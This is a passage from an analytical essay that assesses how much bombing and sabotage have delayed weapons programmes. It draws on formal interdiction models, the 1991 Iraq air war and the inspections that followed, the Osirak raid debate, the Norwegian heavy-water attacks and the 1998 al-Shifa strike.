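If the leaders decide to hurry, the raid may free some of the resources they need. Once the material is delayed to month 22, the design has eight months of slack, so the state can move money and engineers from the design to the repairs. If that shortens the repairs by three months, the set-back falls from eight months to five.

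The threat of further strikes mostly lengthens the delay. A state may build small hidden sites instead of one large one, and Iran Watch suggests that Iran could split its centrifuges between several places so that some would survive another attack. It assumes that the risk of discovery depends on how conspicuous the work is and how long it lasts. If attackers in the example have a 5% chance each month of finding and destroying the hidden plant, it has only a 46% chance of surviving the 15 months it needs. If it is lost, the state has to wait for the main plant in month 22. With a 30% chance that the hidden plant exists, the expected delay rises from 5.9 months to about 7.0.

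Leaders may also put off restarting because they expect to lose whatever they rebuild. Iran Watch lists Iran's weak air defences and Israel's penetration of its nuclear programme among the reasons Iran might hesitate. This kind of delay lasts as long as leaders believe the threat, so its length can't be estimated from the damage at the bombed sites.

### Formal models

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) built a much larger version of the critical-path example in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelling an imaginary country's programme as about 200 linked tasks. An opponent with limited resources chooses which tasks to delay so as to hold up the first small batch of weapons for as long as possible. The builder sees which tasks were delayed and finds the fastest way to finish, by speeding up other tasks or switching to another method of enrichment.

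The project takes 260 weeks without interference and 348 if the opponent delays two tasks. If the builder doesn't notice the interference and so doesn't adapt, it takes 356. Adapting therefore saves only 8 of the 96 weeks of delay, though this may depend on the tasks and delays the researchers assumed. If the builder buys highly enriched uranium instead of making it, the project takes 208 weeks without interference and 244 with two tasks delayed, a set-back of 36 weeks instead of 88. Without interference, buying the uranium saves only a year because much of the other work would have gone on alongside enrichment anyway.

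The case study used fictitious costs and included only mild, non-military ways of delaying a task. Brown and colleagues say the model could also cover bombing, but they did not compare its predictions with the history of any real programme. The model shows how delays combine if the schedule is right, but the schedule is usually what outsiders know least about in a covert programme.

*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* allows the length of each task to vary at random. The programme's opponent can fix a plan in advance or revise it as new information arrives, and the revised plan is closer to a campaign of repeated strikes. The model assumes that task lengths are "memoryless", meaning that the expected time left on a task does not depend on how long the work has been going on. This assumption fits a search for a technical breakthrough better than it fits digging a tunnel, where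 work already done shortens the time left.

*Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks* (Meng, 2025) describes a more recent model, a neural network trained to predict directly from the details of a strike on a buried site how many days a nuclear programme would lose. The preprint reports an average error of 4.17 days, which would be remarkable given that official estimates for the same strike differ by months or years.

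However, Meng trained and tested the network on simulated strikes, so the 4.17 days is the average gap between its predictions and the simulated delays. Those delays rest partly on expert scores and on published estimates for Iran, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's three to six months. A low error shows that the network reproduces the simulation, including any errors in the estimates behind it. Meng acknowledges that suitable data are hard to obtain and that the delay the network should predict is hard to define.

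Meng also attributes the model's four stages of recovery to an IAEA investigation of the damage at Fordow. But the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, and Grossi acknowledged that it could not establish the condition of the equipment without them.

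## What did inspectors find in Iraq after the 1991 air war?

In Iraq, unlike in Iran, inspectors reached the bombed sites within months of the 1991 war. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq from 17 January to 28 February to drive its army out of Kuwait and to destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. After the ceasefire, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare all of these and give them up. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest.

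Two American reviews compare the wartime assessments with what the inspectors found. Civilian and military researchers under the historian Eliot Cohen wrote the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). They had the early inspection reports but no Iraqi archives. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Operation Desert Storm* in 1997.

### What officials claimed during the war

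A week into the bombing, President George H. W. Bush told an audience of reserve officers that pinpoint attacks had left Saddam Hussein unable to build nuclear bombs for a long time to come. By 20 February the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had concluded that air attacks had cut Iraq's capacity to make chemical agents and load them into munitions by 75%. As the war ended, the DIA rated five of the eight nuclear targets it was tracking as destroyed, two as damaged and one as operational.

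GAO reviewed the agency's last wartime report on each target. In these reports, the agency rated 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical targets as destroyed. This rate, 76%, was the highest for any category of strategic target.

Only Bush's claim was about delay, and his phrase "a long time" is too vague to test. The damage ratings are easier to check, because inspectors later compiled lists of what Iraq had owned.

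### Two nuclear targets, then eight, then twenty-one

When the war began, the planners' list contained two nuclear targets: the large research complex at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. When the war ended, the list contained eight. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, inspectors had identified 21 nuclear facilities by the end of October 1991 and regarded 16 of them as main ones.

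Since Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq had been working on three methods of enriching uranium at once, and had hidden and dispersed the work to protect it from bombing. It had made the most progress with calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. Iraq was starting up one calutron plant at Tarmiya and building another at Ash Sharqat. Neither site was listed as a nuclear target when the air war began.

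Planners added Tarmiya to the target list during the war as a suspected nuclear site. They targeted Ash Sharqat because they thought it belonged to the missile programme, and the attack destroyed a uranium enrichment plant that was 85% complete. They added Al Atheer, where Iraq was designing its bomb, only in the last days of the war. Al Furat, where Iraq intended to make centrifuges, was never hit. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), said the coalition had taken it for a general industrial plant.

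Two days after the fighting stopped, planners received a new list of eight nuclear targets in case the bombing resumed. It included parts of Tuwaitha that needed more damage and sites, such as Ash Sharqat, that analysts had not previously linked to the nuclear programme.

GAO calculated that air attacks had severely or moderately damaged three nuclear facilities, less than 15% of those the inspectors identified. That percentage fits a total of 21 facilities, whereas three of the 16 main facilities would be 19%. The DIA had counted seven targets as destroyed or damaged, but the two counts probably use different units, since one target could be a single group of buildings within a larger facility.

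Whichever count is better, the DIA calculated its success rate only from the sites that analysts knew about. They could have graded all eight correctly and still greatly overestimated the damage to the programme. In the disputes about tanks in 1991 and 1999, by contrast, both sides knew roughly what they were counting and disagreed about how many the bombs had hit.

### Tuwaitha

The coalition knew Tuwaitha was a nuclear site and attacked it often. On the third day of the war, 56 F-16 fighters dropped unguided bombs on it, with very poor results. General Buster Glosson, one of the main planners of the air campaign, told Congress after the war that F-117 stealth aircraft attacked the site four nights later and destroyed three of its four reactors.

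GAO found that F-117s attacked the complex on seven more nights, the last more than a month later, and that coalition aircraft dropped 258 bombs on it in all. The DIA said in its final report, on 26 February, that the bombing had severely degraded Iraq's ability to do nuclear research there, but it recommended hitting four more points if the aim was to eliminate the site's functions completely.

On the ground, the physical damage looked at least as bad as the DIA had thought. Inspectors wrote in the IAEA's bulletin that every important building had been hit in the dead centre, which had put it out of action at once. Further bombing had then wrecked what was left.

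But the ruins contained little equipment. Once the war began, Iraq had moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of installations like Tuwaitha and into nearby fields. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that many of the successful strikes on nuclear facilities had accurately hit nearly empty buildings.

### What Iraq moved and hid

Iraq continued to hide equipment after the war. A 1997 IAEA report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how Iraq moved the calutron equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya to sites at Abu Ghraib and Falluja, then kept inspectors out of those sites. A CIA analysis published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* adds that the coalition bombed none of the warehouses and burial sites where Iraq would have kept such equipment or nuclear material.

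Iraq still had the machines it removed from bombed buildings, though it is often unclear whether it removed a given machine before the bombing or after the machine had survived it.

Iraq's own statements were also unreliable. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives the account of David Kay, who led some of the first nuclear inspections. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted only to what it had reported to the IAEA before the war and to a peaceful research programme at Tuwaitha. It revised its declaration again in July, after a confrontation with inspectors at Falluja, but still denied the purpose of Al Atheer. In late September 1991 the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* listed foreign calutron parts and machine tools for making centrifuges that inspectors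 knew of or had heard of but had not found.

Inspectors could also make mistakes, or at least take a long time to prove what they suspected. Iraq told them it had developed its centrifuges at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had long believed that the work took place at Rashdiya, in the northern suburbs of Baghdad, but it confirmed this only in 1995, four years after it began sending teams to Iraq. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, lists 34 IAEA teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997. These inspections provided far more evidence than analysts have when they judge a strike from satellite images, but still took years to produce a full picture.

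### Chemical and biological weapons

The coalition knew Iraq's chemical programme best. The plants were large and Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons in the war with Iran, so nobody doubted that the programme existed. Most of the roughly 970 strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical targets were aimed at it, and they heavily damaged the known production plants. The DIA's figure of 75% is therefore fairly credible as a claim about production.

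The figure was a misleading guide to whether Iraq could still use chemical weapons, because that depended on its existing stock, while factories determine how many weapons a state will have in a few years. In April 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 10,000 nerve-gas warheads, about 1,500 chemical bombs and shells, and 1,000 tons of nerve and mustard gas. By the end of 1992 it had admitted to 150,000 chemical munitions. Iraq fired none of them at the coalition. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, fear of retaliation was the most likely reason, though attacks on Iraqi artillery would also have made chemical weapons harder to use.

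The bombing missed much of the stock partly because the coalition suspected the wrong sites. UNSCOM inspected most of the sites the Americans had suspected. At all but three of the places it investigated, it found no evidence that chemical or biological weapons had been present during the air campaign. One of the three was Khamisiyah, which the coalition had not identified as a chemical target.

The biological programme was the least understood. Coalition aircraft attacked research centres at Salman Pak and Taji, three suspected production plants, and refrigerated bunkers that might have held weapons. In its classified report on the war, the Pentagon said the attacks had destroyed the programme's *known* key research and development facilities. Iraq's main production plant, Al Hakam, south-west of Baghdad, was not among the suspected plants, and the bombing left it untouched. Iraq told inspectors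 that the plant made animal feed.

That story more or less held for four years. Inspectors quickly found proof of military biological research, but no proof that Iraq had turned its agents into weapons. The U.S. Air Force survey therefore suggested in 1993 that some of the bombing might have targeted biological weapons that did not exist, although it noted that large secondary explosions at some sites pointed to weapons of some kind. In mid-1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of anthrax and botulinum agents just before the war. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

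The survey's researchers had far better evidence than anyone had during the war, but they still wrongly concluded from the lack of a find that there had been nothing to hit. The bombing had achieved less than its planners hoped because it had missed the main plant.

### The missile launchers

During the war Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. It launched them from large trucks that could drive off within minutes. American intelligence had estimated before the war that Iraq had about 35 of these mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying around 80, and special forces claimed at least another nine to eleven.

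Iraq later declared 19 launchers. UN teams destroyed ten and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. Iraq may not have declared all its launchers, so these figures do not rule out some wartime losses, and the U.S. Air Force survey says a handful were possible. But neither the survey nor GAO found a confirmed case of an aircraft destroying a mobile launcher.

Most of the claimed launchers were probably real objects that the strikes destroyed, but they may have been decoys or other vehicles. Iraq had scattered decoys around the launch areas, and UN observers could not tell the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. A tanker truck could also look much like a launcher on an aircraft's infrared or radar display. On 30 January, US Central Command showed reporters video of attacks on what it said were at least three, and possibly seven, launchers. The survey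 concludes that these vehicles were far more likely to have been fuel trucks.

Before the war, in late 1990, the US Air Force tested whether its crews could find a real Scud launcher at night. Even with precise coordinates, they found it almost impossible, especially when the missile was not raised for firing. Crews had the same difficulty during the war. Those on patrol saw 42 launches but dropped weapons in only eight cases.

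The attacks may still have interfered with the launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first seven days and 55 in the remaining 36, so the daily rate fell from 4.7 to 1.5. The survey describes it as plausible that the hunt for launchers caused some of the fall. GAO was more doubtful, because the number of launches on a given day was not consistently related to the number of aircraft hunting for launchers, and the rate rose again in the last week. Iraq might have been saving missiles. Harassment could reasonably explain part of the decline, but that would be temporary functional damage, and it does not support the claims that launchers were destroyed.

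### How much did the bombing delay an Iraqi bomb?

The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the air campaign had done no more than "inconvenience" Iraq's plans for nuclear weapons. GAO went further and called the nuclear programme "virtually intact". Both may understate what the bombing did, because counting facilities gives an ore store the same weight as an enrichment plant.

According to the survey, Iraq had everything it needed to build a bomb except enough highly enriched uranium. It had a little over 11 kg, about a third of the 35 kg that one American weapons designer thought it would need. Analysts later estimated that Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat could each have made 15 kg a year once in operation. At full output, the two plants together would have made the missing 24 kg in about ten months, and one plant alone would have taken about nineteen. The accidental destruction of Ash Sharqat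 might therefore have set Iraq back by about nine months, even though it was only one of 21 facilities.

That figure is only illustrative, because neither plant had reached full output and Ash Sharqat was not finished. Iraq was also acquiring the materials and equipment for 20,000 centrifuges, which might have made up for the loss. But the example shows that strikes can cause a considerable delay even when they hit a small share of facilities. It also weakens GAO's explanation that the coalition attacked less than 15% of the facilities because it knew of no more, since the coalition bombed Ash Sharqat without knowing what it was.

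The bombing stopped production even where it broke no equipment, because the calutrons Iraq had hidden, such as those in a field at Falluja, could not enrich uranium there. How long the stoppage would have lasted depends on how soon Iraq would have dared to bring the machines back and how quickly it could have rebuilt the halls and power supply they needed. Most of its scientists and engineers had also moved out of the way of the bombs.

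Iraq's recovery in other industries suggests that it could rebuild quickly. Baghdad's main power station was initially forecast to take two years to repair. By mid-1992, about sixteen months after the war, the station was reportedly running at 90% of its former capacity, although sanctions blocked outside help. The two-year forecast, one of the few forecasts of recovery time from 1991 that can be checked, was too long. Calutron plants would have been harder to repair than a power station because Iraq could not have bought the parts openly, but it had already built one in secret and most of another.

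Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme before it could recover from the bombing, so no one can observe how long recovery would have taken. Iraq's progress before the war is also known only roughly. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb when the war interrupted the programme. A former inspector's history on exportcontrols.info says that, without the war, the enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. Iraq had no bomb by then, but the delay reflects years of inspection as well as the bombing. By mid-1992, according to Kay, UN teams had found and destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programmes than the bombing had destroyed. Iraq had also demolished some facilities itself to conceal what they were.

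In October 1991 the Pentagon's spokesman also defended the bombing by saying that the wartime goal had been to stop Iraq from making nuclear weapons, and that research at a place like Al Atheer gave it no combat power during the war. The campaign met that goal, but it would have done so without striking any nuclear sites, since Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq needed at least another year and a half just to get the material for a bomb. Coalition planners had in any case aimed for a much longer delay.

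GAO gave the best argument for the bombing in a footnote. The air campaign helped to win the war, and defeat made Iraq accept the inspectors who then dismantled its weapons programmes. On this view, the bombing led indirectly to nearly all the destruction that it had failed to cause itself. That is fair for the war as a whole, but the credit belongs to the entire campaign, including the attacks on Iraq's army and the ground offensive, and hardly any of it to the strikes on weapons sites. If the coalition had won the same victory without bombing Tuwaitha, it could have imposed the same inspections, and the inspectors would have had more to dismantle. A government that bombs a nuclear plant without defeating the state that owns it cannot count on such inspections to add to the delay, so an estimate of the set-back from the raid should leave them out.

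## What do archives and statistics show about Osirak and other attacks?

The Iraqi nuclear programme that coalition aircraft bombed in 1991 had changed course after an earlier strike. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha, in under two minutes, before it had ever run. Politicians in the United States and Israel have often cited the raid as proof that bombing can hold back a nuclear programme. Historians can now check that claim against declassified American intelligence and the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, but they still disagree about whether it is true.

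A reactor can produce material for a bomb without an enrichment plant. Uranium-238 in or around the core absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate from the used uranium. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, with the most sophisticated designs needing about 5 kg.

### The claims for the raid

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, as saying shortly after the raid that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "his three, four, five bombs". In the quoted remark, Begin did not say when. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, some intelligence estimates at the time put Iraq one or two years from a bomb and others five to ten.

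In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as many as 15 years. Evidence in the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) makes that figure very hard to defend. Even if Iraq had been about to finish a bomb when the raid took place in June 1981, a 15-year delay would have lasted until 1996. But in 1990 Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run Iraq's secret programme, expected to have the material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Barak's figure makes sense only if we credit the raid with delays that the 1991 war and the later inspections caused.

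Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, made the more modest claim that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough to leave Saddam without a bomb when the 1991 war began. This is true only if Iraq would probably have had one by January 1991 without the raid.

### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France agreed in 1975 to supply a different type, whose core sits in a pool of ordinary water and has few neutrons to spare for making plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium this reactor could have produced. The last column of the table shows 5 kg divided by each estimate.

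| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq could have made the plutonium for Begin's five bombs in just over three years on the Israeli figure, or in 25 years on the CIA's. All these times are optimistic for Iraq, because they assume that it could build the most sophisticated kind of bomb and that nobody interfered. The US Congressional Research Service estimated shortly after the raid that Iraq would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

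The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) calculated that Iraq could get about 1 kg of plutonium a year by loading natural uranium into empty positions in the core, but perhaps 10 kg by building a blanket of uranium around it. The CIA's analysts strongly believed that inspectors or the French would detect a blanket. Much of the gap between the Israeli and American figures may therefore reflect a disagreement about how much Iraq could have produced without being detected.

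### Would anyone have noticed?

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium in secret. French technicians were always working at the reactor, and the agreement with France allowed them to inspect it until 1989. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, probably six core loads instead of three or four, according to the CIA. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

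The best reason to doubt this argument is that Iraq had already kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. It could have found another excuse later. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel.

Iraqi testimony doesn't settle whether Iraq could have secretly diverted plutonium from Osirak. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq and became the best-known witness to its nuclear programme, co-wrote a 1998 article saying the Iraqis had believed they could evade inspection. In 2003 he said it had been difficult to cheat with Osirak. His co-author, the former inspector David Albright, came to think Hamza exaggerated his experience, and another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, said Hamza had hardly worked on weapons. Khadduri called the idea of diverting plutonium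 from Osirak "delusional".

France also took secret technical precautions, according to a US National Security Archive history republished by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). These included irradiating the fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to steal. After the raid, France decided that a rebuilt reactor would get only fuel enriched to about 7%, which Iraq could not have used in a bomb. Defenders of the attack can reasonably ask whether France would have insisted on this without it. Reiter thinks France might have, because it had developed the new fuel in the late 1970s and, a month before the raid, had elected a president who favoured tighter export controls.

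The raid left intact an obvious source of bomb material, about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93% that France had shipped to Iraq in 1980. In 1983 the CIA's analysts wrote that Iraq could no longer divert this fuel until it had rebuilt the reactor. In 1990, with the reactor still in ruins, Iraq started a crash programme to divert the fuel for a bomb.

### What Iraq did next

The first American forecasts were about how long rebuilding would take. The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq*, an interagency assessment of 1 July 1981, estimated that Iraq would need several years to rebuild its nuclear facilities even if it found willing suppliers. Two years later the CIA's analysts thought that France could restore Osirak in one to three years. France declined, and the reactor never reopened. The set-back was permanent if measured by the time taken to restore the site, but Iraq was meanwhile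 working towards a bomb in other ways.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in the New Statesman, dates the start of Iraq's secret, well-funded weapons programme to September 1981. In June 1983 CIA analysts still saw no identifiable weapons programme. Every route they listed as giving Iraq any chance of getting bomb material by the early 1990s relied on a reactor that would make plutonium, but Iraq chose to enrich uranium instead. The analysts predicted that Iraq would not have the material before the 1990s unless it got significant new foreign help, and Iraq had none by then. Their date was correct even though they were wrong about the route, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that the forecasters understood the programme.

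Reiter argues that the Osirak raid strengthened Saddam's commitment to building a nuclear weapon. Jafar had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. After the raid, Saddam brought him back, told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and made a secret bomb the goal. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

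Those figures would mean more than 17 times as many scientists and 25 times as much money. But they come from Hamza and from Jafar's memoirs, and Reiter doesn't say whether the sums are annual budgets or totals. They also measure effort, which is a poor guide to how fast the programme progressed. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used newer Iraqi sources and found gross inefficiencies in the enlarged programme. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, since enriching uranium takes more people and equipment than running a reactor that someone else has built.

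### The case that the raid bought time

Reiter describes a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett as the best-argued defence of the raid. Tamsett pointed out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, ten years after the attack. He argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which was harder and posed problems it could not solve in time. Without the raid, Iraq might also have spent the money on secret reactors to make plutonium.

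The first part of this argument is well supported. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it had compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the slower and harder route, but she thinks the raid increased the long-term danger, because Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and was on the verge of being able to make a bomb ten years later.

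Reiter replies to Tamsett that Iraq could not have used the easier plutonium route. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq could have kept the plutonium. A secret reactor was no more promising. Iraq began such a project in 1985 but had essentially abandoned it by 1988, and the IAEA found that it had never got beyond theoretical studies. The plan also relied on parts from the wreck of Osirak.

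Reiter also argues that Iraq would have had no usable bomb in 1991 even with plenty of plutonium. Its scientists had still not fully solved several design problems, including the explosive lenses that compress the core, and they would have needed to solve most of these whether the core was uranium or plutonium. If he is right, Pollack's claim fails. Designers who expected plutonium in 1985 might have worked faster than designers who knew that the enrichment teams were years behind, which weakens Reiter's argument. But for Hamza's claim that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid to be true, a much smaller staff would have had to solve the same problems sooner.

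### Three different baselines

Most of this dispute concerns the baseline, meaning what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Both sides accept that Iraq turned to enrichment and had no bomb in 1991. To see roughly how much the baseline matters, suppose that Iraq would have had enriched uranium for one bomb at the start of 1993 if the war had not intervened, and that an intact Osirak would have begun making plutonium at the start of 1982.

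- If nobody had stopped Iraq, the Israeli estimate of the reactor's output implies that the raid delayed the material by just over ten years, the CIA's by six, and the shortest time given by the Congressional Research Service by one.
- If France and the IAEA had prevented any diversion, and Iraq would have started secret enrichment in 1981 anyway, the raid caused no delay.
- If they had prevented it, and Iraq would otherwise have waited until 1985 to start, the raid brought the material forward by about four years.

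The long delays depend on Iraq deceiving French technicians for months or years while using fuel that France supplied, which seems unlikely. But the case for a negative set-back, in which the attack sped up the programme, is weaker than it looks. *The Osirak fallacy* (Betts) says that the attack may have accelerated the programme, and *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) says that it spurred Saddam's desire for nuclear weapons. Saddam already had that desire, however. In 1975 he publicly called the purchase of the French reactors a step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979, according to Hamza, he ordered his scientists to build one. If inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak, he might have turned to a secret programme even without the attack.

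Braut-Hegghammer's research weakens this objection. She found that Osirak was meant to teach Iraq skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor without inspections. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her account as showing that the programme was basically drifting before 1981. Khadduri likewise says the weapons programme began only after the raid. The evidence is therefore consistent with a set-back of a few years in either direction, but not with one of ten years or more.

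### Heavy water in Norway

The Allied attacks on the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War show a different difficulty. The plant was German scientists' only source of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and which they had chosen to slow the neutrons in their planned reactors. British commandos tried and failed to destroy the plant in 1942, and several other attacks followed. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. According to Fuhrmann, the bombing set back production by a few months.

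The most important effect of the bombing, more than the lost production, may have been Germany's decision to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway. Germany had grown tired of the attacks and tried to ship the cargo out by ferry in 1944, but saboteurs sank the ferry. An estimate made the morning after the air raid could have been right about the repairs and still have missed this loss, which depended on how Germany reacted and what the Allies did next.

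Neither loss can be converted directly into a delay to a German bomb. Germany needed a working reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium before heavy water could contribute to a weapon, and it finished the war without a working reactor. Either loss delayed the reactor only if the supply of heavy water determined when it could be finished.

### Comparing the attacks

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, all carried out by states to delay a bomb. They found evidence that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because they often missed or because the attackers didn't know where the critical sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb.

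To judge delay, the researchers had to decide in each case how the programme would have progressed without the attack. For Osirak they drew on both Reiter and Tamsett, who disagree about this. Combining Osirak with 15 other cases cannot settle which of them is right.

There are also fewer than 16 separate cases. Fuhrmann's survey of attacks on states without nuclear weapons covers only four countries' programmes (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), and several attacks hit the same sites. Iran bombed Osirak eight months before Israel did, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the Iranian power plant at Bushehr. Braut-Hegghammer, writing for the Belfer Center, counts only three campaigns aimed specifically at nuclear sites, in Norway in 1942–43, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

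Suppose researchers typically misjudge a programme's baseline by three years. Averaging 16 independent cases would reduce the typical error to nine months, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Averaging four independent cases would leave an error of 18 months, which could easily hide a modest delay or make one appear where there was none. If the researchers tend to err in the same direction, for instance because they rely on worst-case intelligence, averaging doesn't remove that bias, however many cases they have.

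Attackers also choose their targets, so the programmes they bomb differ from those they leave alone. None of the four attacked countries in Fuhrmann's survey had built a bomb by the time he wrote. He also lists programmes that other states seriously considered bombing but did not, including those of China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All six countries have built nuclear weapons. Comparing only these outcomes would make bombing look almost perfectly effective.

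The failure of attacked countries to build a bomb does not show that the attacks stopped them. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main site and were not close to a bomb, so they were easier to attack and less likely to succeed anyway. Germany lost the Second World War, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after 1991. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences, and countries that can make an attack dangerous may also be better at building bombs.

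Selection can also make attacks look less effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, but it examines why states attack, not how much delay results. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If the leaders who seem most threatening are also the most determined to have a bomb, their programmes will tend to recover quickly, and a simple comparison of attacked and unattacked programmes will understate how much an attack would delay a less determined state.

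Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends on how far a programme has advanced. States at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, those that have mastered the whole process may speed up, and those in between may do either. This is plausible, but she presents it only as a hypothesis. Her main case, Iraq, does not fit it well, because the CIA described the programme as rudimentary shortly before the 1981 raid, and she argues that the raid made Iraq more determined. There are only three targeted campaigns to study, so one exception is a large share of the evidence.

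Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that many of the conditions behind past successes were missing in Iran. Iran had several important sites instead of one and could already enrich uranium itself, so an attacker could not expect it to wait, as Iraq had, for a foreign supplier to replace what it lost.

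## How did claims about smaller raids and sabotage hold up?

Both sides of the Osirak dispute agree that the target was a reactor and that the bombs wrecked it, so they disagree mostly about delay. Attackers can also misjudge what a target was or how badly they damaged it. Six smaller operations between 1998 and 2021 include examples of each kind of error, though some of the verdicts are still disputed.

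### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in retaliation for the bombing of two US embassies in East Africa. President Bill Clinton said that day that the factory was "involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons" (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*). A US official quoted by The Independent claimed "high confidence" that the factory made an ingredient used only for the nerve agent VX. He also said the United States had seen no commercial products from the plant.

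The only physical evidence officials cited was a soil sample that tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that an agent supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack and a laboratory analysed it a month later, but that officials released few other details. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the missiles arrived. A trace in the soil outside a factory also can't show whether someone made the chemical inside, stored it there or spilled it while passing.

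After the strike, a chemist named Thomas Tullius had samples from 13 places at the site tested. None contained EMPTA or its breakdown product, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet. Tullius was working for lawyers representing the factory's owner, who denied any link to chemical weapons and later sued the US government. But one sample came from a septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole plant and survived intact, which made it a good place to look for traces of EMPTA if the factory had produced it in quantity. The US government refused to let independent analysts check its own sample.

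The best evidence for the suspicion about al-Shifa comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda. The New York Review of Books reports that his testimony in an American court partly corroborated the claim that the group had been involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. This makes the suspicion more reasonable, but Khartoum is a large city, and such work somewhere in it would not show that al-Shifa was the site.

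The Clinton administration was right about the damage but probably wrong about the target, though the latter is still disputed. Officials did not announce a delay, and if the factory made only medicines, destroying it did not delay chemical weapons.

### Operation Desert Fox, 1998

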